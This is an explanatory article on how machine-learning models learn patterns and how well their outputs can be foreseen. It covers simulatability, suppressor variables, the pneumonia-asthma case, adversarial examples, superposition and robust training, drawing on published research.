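# Understanding the patterns machine learning finds and foreseeing what trained models will output

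## What it means to understand a learned pattern and to foresee an output

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay can run a fitting procedure on its records of past loans to find the combination of facts about borrowers that best separates those who repaid from those who did not. Such combinations often predict well, but they are often hard for people to read, and some of the readable ones seem implausible. The people who build these programs also want to predict what a program will do, sometimes before it has been built.

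### Fitting a model to examples

A *model* is a formula, sometimes an enormous one, that turns an input into a prediction. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the basic procedure for building and using one. The analyst starts with a family of formulas such as $y = f(a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n)$, where the x's are facts about a case and the a's are numbers yet to be chosen. The fitting procedure uses past cases, called the *training data*, to choose the a's that bring the formula's predictions closest to what happened. For example, the training data might be the hourly rainfall at a beach, and the resulting formula might be $y = f(5x_1 + \dots + 9x_n)$. Given a new case, the formula produces a figure such as 6.1342%, which could be the chance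 of rain in a given hour.

A *feature* is any property of an input that a model can use to make its prediction. In credit scoring, experts mostly choose the features by hand, such as length of employment. A neural network forms features during training, without programmers specifying them. It passes the input through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its *weight*. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and these adjustments produce the features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers come to detect edges while deeper layers combine edges into faces or objects.

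The large models behind chatbots go through several rounds of training. In *pre-training*, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. In *reinforcement learning*, the model trains on its own outputs instead of supplied answers. A score called the *reward signal* rates each output, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score may reflect people's stated preferences or come from an automatic check on, for instance, a piece of mathematics. The difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning matters a good deal for foreseeing the result. A developer can, at least in principle, read a fine-tuning set beforehand, but in reinforcement learning can fix only the tasks and the scoring in advance.

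All these methods favour patterns that hold in the training data. As Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, developers usually test a model on examples held back at random from the same pool, so the test covers only similar cases. Once the model is in use, shoppers' tastes change and shops stock new products. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use, and a *spurious pattern* is a correlation that holds in the training data but fails in the data received in use.

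Using a model can itself cause the shift. Lipton retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose model for predicting death from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. In the hospital records, those patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would lose that treatment and the pattern would no longer hold.

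### Inscrutable and nonintuitive

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two reasons a person may not understand a model. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are too many, too complex or too interdependent for a person to follow. This problem is separate from secrecy and from a lack of programming skill, since even an expert with full access to the model may be unable to follow it. A pattern is *nonintuitive* when a person can state it clearly but has no sensible account of why it holds. The paper takes its example of a nonintuitive pattern from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which style of shoe to advertise to people based on the fruit they most often eat for breakfast.

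Selbst and Barocas deliberately avoid the more familiar words "unintuitive" and "counterintuitive". They take "unintuitive" to describe a result that people would not expect but easily understand once it is explained, and "counterintuitive" to describe the opposite of what people expect. Both words assume that people have some relevant intuition, and they have none in the case of shoes and fruit.

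The asthma rule is counterintuitive because doctors expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous, but the aggressive treatment of asthma patients explains it. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had relied on a diagnosis of skin cancer instead. Even a specialist would have no ready explanation for that pattern, but it would be wrong to simply dismiss it as an accident of the data.

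The two complaints need different remedies. An inscrutable model needs a description of its rules that people can understand. Such a description doesn't help with a nonintuitive pattern, because the rule is already clear and what's missing is the reason for it. Selbst and Barocas would look for that reason partly in documentation of how developers built the model. Critics often blame the whole difficulty on "mere correlation" and ask for causes. Selbst and Barocas reply that causes can be just as strange, since human behaviour is the product of mood, sleep, food and much else. That seems right, but they also grant that causal models would predict more reliably, which is important to anyone worried about distribution shift.

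### What makes a model hard to follow

Selbst and Barocas name four mathematical properties that affect inscrutability. In a *linear* model, a given change in the input always changes the output by the same amount, which makes the model easy to extrapolate. In a *monotonic* relationship, increasing the input always moves the output in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same amount. A *continuous* relationship has no sudden jumps. The fourth property, *dimensionality*, is the number of variables. People can graph two or three variables, but with more they soon lose track of how the variables interact.

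A real credit-scoring system, which the article takes from work by the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, violated the first three with one variable. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than 6 months got 39 points. Those who had lived there for 6 months to 1 year and 5 months got 30, and those who had lived there for 1 year and 6 months to 3 years and 5 months got 27. The score returned to 39 only after 7 and a half years. The points fall and later rise, the steps are unequal, and an applicant loses nine points overnight on reaching six months.

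Anyone can look up a single variable, even an odd one, in a short table. Scores become hard to foresee mainly when there are many variables and their effects depend on one another. Suppose an applicant's score uses ten variables with five bands each. If the points add up, 50 table entries describe the entire system. If the points for each band depend on where the applicant falls on all the other variables, the table needs $5^{10}$ entries, or 9,765,625.

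*Simulatability* is the degree to which a person can work out a model's output from its input. Under Lipton's strict version, a person must be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. By this test, a model's size matters more than its type. A linear model with thousands of variables, or a very deep decision tree (a branching series of questions), may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton points out that size is ambiguous. A tree twenty yes-or-no questions deep can have more than a million end points, but any single prediction takes at most twenty answers, so a person could check one prediction by hand without understanding the whole model.

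Researchers have no agreed way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers. An earlier study it cites measured the gap between a person's estimate and the true output. The meaning of the term has also broadened. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), it still means that a person can inspect the whole model and calculate the answer. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), it means how well someone predicts a model's outputs when given its explanations, which a model could do well on even if nobody can read its weights.

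On either usage, this understanding is thin. Selbst and Barocas call it "remarkably flat and functional" and treat it as a minimum. A person could apply the shoe-and-fruit rule without error and still have no idea why it works.

### What a developer might foresee

A developer may want to foresee a model's average score, such as the share of test questions it will get right. Or they may want to know whether it will ever behave in a certain way, such as giving out dangerous instructions, or exactly what words it will output for a given prompt. They can ask each of these questions about a trained model or one that has yet to be trained.

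Predictions have been most accurate for average scores. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, showed that a language model's average error on a broad body of text falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and weights. Specific abilities improved much less smoothly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-weight version got 8% right and the 175-billion-weight version got 80% right. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a given day.

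An average is also a poor guide to single cases. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics contest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this score gives no informed estimate for individual problems, even when one is known to be very easy and another very hard. A forecaster who has only the average must give every problem the same chance of success. The usual measure of such forecasts is AUROC, which here is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random success above a random failure. This forecaster's AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

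*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the point with six imaginary self-driving systems, all of which have the same average performance of 62.5%. The first does worse or better according to how winding the road is, and the second according to the fog. Two more depend on both, and the last two show no simple pattern. A passenger with a weather report can use the second car sensibly and can do little with the last. The paper then defines unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any forecaster of a chosen type can reach on a chosen budget:

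$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\,[S(\hat p, v)]$$

In this definition, $\hat p$ is the forecast, $v$ is what happened, and $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the set of forecasters the budget allows. $S$ is a penalty such as the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over cases. Predictability therefore depends on both the system and the forecaster, so the foggy-weather car is hard to predict for anyone who cannot observe fog. Even the best forecaster may have some error. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast still scores $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. A system that always fails can be forecast perfectly, with a score of zero, so the paper recommends weighing predictability together with performance.

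The kinds of behaviour a model can produce are harder to foresee than its average behaviour, because nobody can try every input. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found prompts that got it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues consider this typical of open-ended models, whose behaviour may stay unknown until someone happens to find the input that produces it. Legal foreseeability also concerns kinds, since it depends on whether a reasonable person should have expected that kind of harm.

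Developers often don't want to foresee a particular output. A firm that asks a model for a marketing speech hopes for some surprise in the wording, and needs to know only that the speech will follow the outline and offend nobody. Even getting the same output twice takes work. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers set the "temperature" to 0, so that the model always takes the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), which in theory should make every run identical. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

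The texts differed because of rounding. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When the researchers used software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. That made the output repeatable, but a developer would still have to run the model once to learn what the text was.

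### Foresight without understanding, and the reverse

Ganguli and colleagues' curve can be extended to a larger model without knowing what any weight does. Zhou and colleagues predicted success on individual questions, also without using the models' inner workings. They had a language model rate more than 16,000 test questions on 18 scales of difficulty, such as how much logical reasoning or social science a question demands, and added a rating for how hard the answer is to guess. They then used these ratings and the results of 15 language models to fit a simple predictor of success for each model. The predictors' average AUROC was about 0.84. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defends this approach in principle. It argues that if a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than explaining it afterwards.

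The asthma rule is the reverse case. It fits on one line, any doctor could apply it, and there is a good explanation for why it held in the records. None of this helped anyone foresee it. The researchers found the rule after training, by inspecting the result.

Still, understanding a pattern and foreseeing an output are not wholly independent. The best hint of this is in Zhou and colleagues' results, where the predictor built on features that people can name lost the least accuracy on whole benchmarks kept out of its training, a distribution shift for the predictor itself. Its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.75, while that of a fine-tuned language model fell from 0.84 to 0.69. A third predictor, which used numerical summaries of each question's wording that people can't interpret, fell from just over 0.80 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. This is a single experiment on models that newer ones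 have long since surpassed, and Zhou and colleagues think broader training data would close much of the gap.

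## Recognising why an accurate pattern can look wrong or stay invisible

The asthma rule makes sense to anyone who remembers how hospitals treat asthma patients. Other accurate patterns baffle people for different reasons. A model may use one input only to correct another, and the first input's weight can then have the opposite sign from what people expect. The evidence may also be spread so thinly across thousands of inputs that none seems to matter, and in images it can consist of variations too faint to see.

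### Inputs that cancel noise

Suppose an analyst wants to predict an outcome $y$, equal to some hidden quantity $z$, from two imperfect measurements. The same disturbance $d$ affects both. Let $z$ and $d$ be independent, each with variance 1, and let

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d + 0.5z.$$

Both measurements tend to rise with the outcome. The correlation with $y$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, for $x_1$ and $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}$, about 0.45, for $x_2$. Anyone who plotted the data would expect two positive weights, but the exact predictor is

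$$y = 2x_1 - 2x_2 = (2z + 2d) - (2d + z) = z.$$

The weight on $x_2$ is negative because $x_2$ consists mostly of disturbance, and subtracting it removes the disturbance from $x_1$. The subtraction also removes half of the signal, which the factor of 2 restores. Since $x_2 = x_1 - 0.5z$, a higher $x_2$ means a lower outcome among cases with the same $x_1$. The weight describes the relationship within those matched cases and the correlation describes it across all cases, so both signs are right. Dropping $x_2$ because its sign looked wrong would leave only $x_1$, which explains half of the variance in $y$, whereas the two together explain all of it.

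Statisticians call an input that helps in this way a *suppressor variable*. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) reserve the name for an input that is not associated with the outcome but is related to an input that is. $x_2$ does not quite qualify, because it contains a little of $z$. Without that $0.5z$, the predictor becomes $y = x_1 - x_2$, in which $x_2$ has a weight of −1 and a correlation of zero with the outcome. Wilming and colleagues work through this strict case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023).

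An input that looks useless can even get a larger weight than an informative one. Haufe and Wilming's group considers two inputs with correlated noise, only one of which carries any information about the outcome. In the best linear predictor, the ratio of the uninformative input's weight to the informative one's is $-c\,s_1/s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative and uninformative inputs and $c$ is the correlation between the two noises. With $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 1$ and $c = 0.8$, the uninformative input's weight is 1.6 times as large as the informative one's and has the opposite sign.

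This matters wherever people read a model's weights as a map of what is going on, as brain researchers did for years. In 2014, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, set out which methods allow such a reading. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates, but a large weight on a sensor may only show that the sensor picks up noise that the model subtracts.

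The 2024 paper gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model predicts better if it compares each patient's reading with the baseline for that age. The model therefore gives age a weight, which a doctor may misread as a sign that it treats old age as a risk factor. The same misreading can occur with sex or race. A large weight on such an attribute may mean only that the model uses it to adjust another input, though this distinction may not matter legally.

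LIME, SHAP and several other popular tools for scoring the importance of inputs can also credit suppressors, according to Haufe, Wilming and colleagues. They think suppressors occur widely in real data. But *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which tested explanation methods on artificial data containing suppressors, cautions that their effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields. An analyst with a suspicious weight can at least check for the effect by refitting the model without the other input. In the example above, the best weight on $x_2$ alone is +0.4, so the sign flips when $x_1$ is removed.

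### Patterns left by past decisions

Hospital records describe both patients and the treatment they received. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the asthma rule to a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on real patients because of the asthma rule, which a third, less accurate method had produced in readable form.

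Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and this aggressive treatment explains the rule. Without hospital treatment, these patients would have been at much higher risk than others.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule, and they knew they could try to remove it by retraining without asthma patients, deleting the asthma input or changing the recorded outcomes. Deleting the input would probably have been less effective than it sounds, because the records also included wheezing, which could have carried part of the same pattern. They decided against using the networks because the networks might have learned other rules like it. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody could have discovered this by reading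 the network.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a few two-way combinations, so a person can inspect each part on its own. Its AUROC was 0.857, the best of the five methods they compared. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the 1990s project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they wanted further investigation before removing either curve. People could spot a suspicious pattern by inspecting the model, but only someone who knew the hospital could explain it.

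Some of the oddities came from record-keeping. For 91% of patients the recorded heart rate was 0, because staff entered that value when they hadn't measured the rate or assumed it was normal, and nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Patients whose blood urea nitrogen wasn't measured were at lower risk, presumably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look healthy. The missing value was useful to the model because it reflected a doctor's judgement. X-ray models that detect which hospital took the image similarly benefit from how the data were collected.

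Predicted risk rose smoothly with age over most of the range but jumped at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement, which changes people's activity and health insurance. The second might come from doctors treating very old patients differently, or from too little data. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) advised being suspicious of any jump at a round number, since human, social or policy effects almost always cause it.

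The talk also points out that the unrepaired model in the asthma case is a good one for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get, and asthma patients get good care. The same pattern is dangerous when a doctor uses it to decide whether to admit someone, because the doctor wants to know what would happen without that care.

### Many weak cues

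A prediction can also be reliable when each cue behind it is weak. Suppose the outcome $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of $n$ cues equals $0.1y$ plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. A guess based on one cue is right only 54% of the time. Averaging the cues keeps the signal at 0.1 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is $0.1\sqrt{n}$. A guess based on the average is right 84% of the time with 100 cues and 99.9% of the time with 1,000.

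No single cue can explain a prediction that depends on a thousand weak ones. Removing any one of them barely changes the accuracy, so an analyst who tests them one at a time will conclude that none of them matters. Models that can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina may work this way, although they could equally rely on a single cue that nobody has noticed.

The calculation depends heavily on the noise in the cues being independent. If the noise in any two cues has a correlation of 0.01, averaging never exceeds 84% accuracy, however many cues there are, because the shared part of the noise doesn't average out. A model can do better only if another input, a suppressor, lets it subtract the shared noise. Real data can easily combine many weak cues with suppressors, which makes individual weights even harder to interpret.

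Caruana and colleagues' second case study shows how terms accumulate in practice. They trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using 3,956 facts about each of 195,901 patients. The model has 4,456 terms, each of which adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of the odds of readmission. The average patient has an 8.91% chance of readmission, or log odds of about −2.32. For one patient the model gave about 93%, or log odds of about +2.53, so the terms together raised the log odds by nearly 4.9.

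The largest term, for doses of the steroid prednisone, contributed 0.33. On its own it would raise an average patient's chance from 8.91% to about 12%. The six largest terms, all for drugs, together contributed 1.54, enough to raise that chance to about 31%. The rest of the increase to 93% came from smaller terms. None of these can have been larger than the sixth-largest term, 0.18, so there must have been at least about 19 of them.

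A doctor could still learn something from the list. The six drugs suggest aggressive chemotherapy for a cancer that may not be responding, which is a good reason to expect the patient to return. The theme of the prediction is therefore easy to understand, but it is harder to see why the prediction is so strong. The researchers say that often fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient, few enough for someone to read through with some effort. A prediction about an image may depend on thousands of faint relations between pixels, which may have no common theme.

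### Signals people cannot perceive

If someone shifts each of a thousand weak cues by 0.2 against the true answer, a fifth of the noise already in each cue, the average signal goes from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$. A predictor that uses this average goes from being right 99.9% of the time to being wrong 99.9% of the time, although no single cue has changed enough to attract attention. Image classifiers behave similarly. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so slightly that people don't notice, yet the model changes its answer.

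For some years most researchers treated adversarial examples as a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of them exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with labels $y$ of +1 or −1. A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if

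$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

which means that it correlates with the label. It is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still does so after an opponent has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

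The scaled average of the thousand weak cues has a $\rho$ of about 0.95. If the opponent can move each cue by 0.2, the second expression falls to −0.95, so the feature is useful but non-robust. A single strong cue, equal to $y$ plus noise of variance 1, has a $\rho$ of only 0.71 and gives 84% accuracy when used alone, but its second expression is still 0.57 after a shift of 0.2. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so nothing in it favours the strong cue. Ilyas and colleagues similarly point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

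Their best-known experiment tests whether such features are enough to classify normal images. It used CIFAR-10, which contains tiny photographs in ten classes, and a reduced version of the larger ImageNet collection. They first trained an ordinary network. For each training image, they then picked a target class, altered the pixels very slightly until the network assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person the whole training set looked wrongly labelled. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

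They picked the target labels in two ways. In the random version, the visible content of an image has almost no relation to its new label. In the shifted version, every image from one class gets the same wrong label, so a model that relies on the visible content learns the wrong answer.

| Training set | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
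| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The shifted result is more striking, because a network that relied on what people see would have labelled the dogs as cats and scored close to zero.

The experiment also suggests why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If the data contain these features, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted set, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

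### The objections of 2019

The journal *Distill* published responses and the authors' replies, which are still the best guide to how much the experiment proves.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the small alterations contain faint traces of visible features and found that they do in the random set. A linear model that used only provably robust features reached 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 images after training on that set. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which looks like the ImageNet figure; the paper's CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) After training on the shifted set, the same method scored 6.81%, below chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had built the shifted set partly to rule out such leakage. Goh agreed that the shifted result stands, so its 43.7% is a better figure to quote than the random set's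 63.3%.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from mislabelled images without the alterations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on normal ones. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels pass on what the first network has learned, a process called *distillation*. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this description and argued that it supports their own position. If the first network labels a horse on green grass as a frog, the second can learn that green goes with frogs, which is a useful feature. That answer seems fair, but Wallace's result does show that learning from absurd-looking labels is not by itself evidence of patterns people can't see, and that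 such evidence has to come from how small the alterations are.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) is the most damaging response to the paper's title. Nakkiran looked for alterations that fool one network while leaving ten others with the right answer. These fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for alterations made by the standard method. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on normal images, so some adversarial examples contain nothing that helps a network classify normal images. Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features in the data, which was to tell all-black from all-white images with 10% of the labels wrong. A network that had memorised the wrong labels could be fooled by changes of 0.01 per pixel, though a perfect classifier could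 withstand changes of 0.9.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to say that all adversarial examples are features, only that fixing faults in models won't remove the ones that are. They also claimed that networks trained on the shifted set rely more on the invisible features than on the visible ones. Nakkiran's own repetition with the standard method gave mixed results. When the limit applied to the overall size of the alteration, the new network gave the correct class 33.2% of the time and the shifted class 27.3%, so the invisible features had more influence. When the limit applied to each pixel separately, it gave the correct class 23.7% of the time and the shifted class 40.4%, so the visible features had more influence.

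The definition of a non-robust feature has a weakness. If a robust feature is combined with a component that stays at zero on every natural image but reacts to tiny artificial changes, the sum predicts exactly as well as before but counts as non-robust. Nakkiran therefore called the definition vacuous, since every data set has non-robust features by that standard, and Goh made a similar point with a worked construction. The reply to *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* concedes that the theory allows such hybrids but argues that the experiment excludes them. With hybrids, altering an image would change only the added component, so a network trained on the altered images with shifted labels would associate the robust feature with the wrong labels and fail on normal images. The network didn't fail, so the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

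### Why such features exist

The 2019 experiments used small photographs and networks that are small by today's standards, and researchers have since looked for the same features elsewhere. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on the altered, relabelled images did better than chance on all five. They reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The targets were random, so Goh's leakage could explain part of this, but probably not all of it.

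That leaves open whether the fragility belongs to the data or to the way networks store what they learn. Several recent studies favour storage, through an effect called *superposition*. A layer of a network computes a list of numbers, and one might expect a list of 20 numbers to hold at most 20 features. It can hold many more if few of them are present at once, provided that each feature has its own direction in the 20-dimensional space and the directions overlap a little. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

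$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where $a_j$ is the true strength of the feature, $v_j$ is its direction (of length 1) and the sum is interference from the others. On normal inputs the sum stays small. An opponent can nudge many features at once so that the interference adds up. Fifty features that each overlap with the target by 0.1, each nudged by 0.1, add 0.5 to the reading. The alteration looks like meaningless noise because the fifty features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

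Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in toy networks that represent 100 features with only 20 numbers. Increasing superposition generally made the networks easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether training against attacks reduced superposition, which they had to estimate indirectly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features to calculate what the best attack should be. In their toy networks, the attacks found by a standard search closely matched the calculation, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical and random changes score 0. As networks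 arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%.

This account can also explain the relabelling result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right, so a second network can learn from them. The cause of the fragility matters in practice. If the fragile patterns are in the data, any model that achieves the last few points of accuracy will use them, whereas if the cause is crowding, a network with more room for features might be less fragile. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of the vulnerability, one that complements the explanation from data.

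In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect the two by training toy networks on artificial data with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features. A network trained to resist attacks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust ones. This match is less impressive than it sounds, because Elimadi made the non-robust features thirty times fainter than the others and so the easiest to overwhelm. Still, in half of the settings an ordinarily trained network kept all 100 features, so faintness alone doesn't explain the loss.

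A third explanation is geometric. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with over 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the space of possible images has 3,072 dimensions. For an ordinary network, the "cat" set spreads over about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class spread over about 10 on the same measure. Most images in the network's set look like noise to people. Since the set nearly fills the space of possible images, a picture of a dog is always close to some part of it. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, showed the same pattern, and its set for a string of gibberish was as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom". This describes the vulnerability more than it explains its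 cause, since crowding or fragile data might both produce such sets.

None of these studies has refuted Nakkiran's point. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps a separate category of "adversarial bugs" that don't use features of the data directly. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which networks trained to resist attacks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features. This second finding matters more for understanding a model, because it means that patterns nobody can see may determine its output in everyday cases, even without an attacker.

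### Training for features people recognise

A developer can discourage fragile features during training. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the inputs as they are. *Robust training*, also called adversarial training, minimises the error on the worst nearby version of each input:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for the error. At each step the procedure searches for the small change that does the most harm and trains the network on the result. The average of a thousand weak cues is then a liability, and the single strong cue is worth keeping.

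Ilyas and colleagues showed that training data can pass resistance to attacks from one network to another. They took a robustly trained network and, for each training image, altered an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same features inside that network. A second network, given only ordinary training on these new images, was accurate on normal images and also resisted attacks. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the second network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

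The surviving features tend to be ones that people recognise. Mouton and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected how a robust network and an ordinary one classified a scan of a right kidney. The robust network's pixels lay mostly on the relevant anatomy and stayed there when the researchers altered the image slightly, while the ordinary network's map looked almost like noise and changed markedly. Gorton and Lewis found that a tool for separating a layer's activity into individual features also worked better on robust networks, as we would expect if those networks pack fewer features together.

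Robust training lowers accuracy on familiar data. In Mouton and colleagues' tests the drop was between 2 and 12 percentage points, with the score on tissue slides falling from 88.55% to 76.08%. On blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images, robust training usually helped, though chest X-rays were an exception. On degraded retinal scans it raised accuracy from 27.72% to 60.90%. The test images were only 32 pixels across and the damage was artificial, so a hospital should be careful about applying these figures to scans from a new machine. Still, a developer who expects conditions to change has more reason to accept lower accuracy on familiar data to get robust features.

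Robust training also leaves networks far from classifying images as people do. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the more robust ones confidently labelled smaller sets of images as cats or dogs, but even the most robust had sets of about 250 dimensions, compared with 10 for real photographs. When they generated images that one of the most robust networks classified confidently, they could recognise a horse, a dog and a deer, but most of the other classes still looked like noise.

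## Finding out which pattern a trained model uses

An analyst who needs to know what a model relies on can save a lot of work by training a readable model from the start. If the model is unreadable, the easiest method is to change the input and see how the output changes. Scoring each part of the input by its influence takes more work, and studying the numbers inside the network takes the most. Selbst and Barocas also list the option of approximating the complex model with a simpler one and reading that.

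### Models that people can read

Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model is of a type called *additive*, with the formula

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of death, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, each $f_i$ is a curve for one input, and each $f_{ij}$ covers one of a few chosen pairs of inputs. Plots of these terms show the whole model, but they need careful reading because when two inputs overlap, as asthma and wheezing do, the fitting procedure can divide their joint effect between the two curves in many ways.

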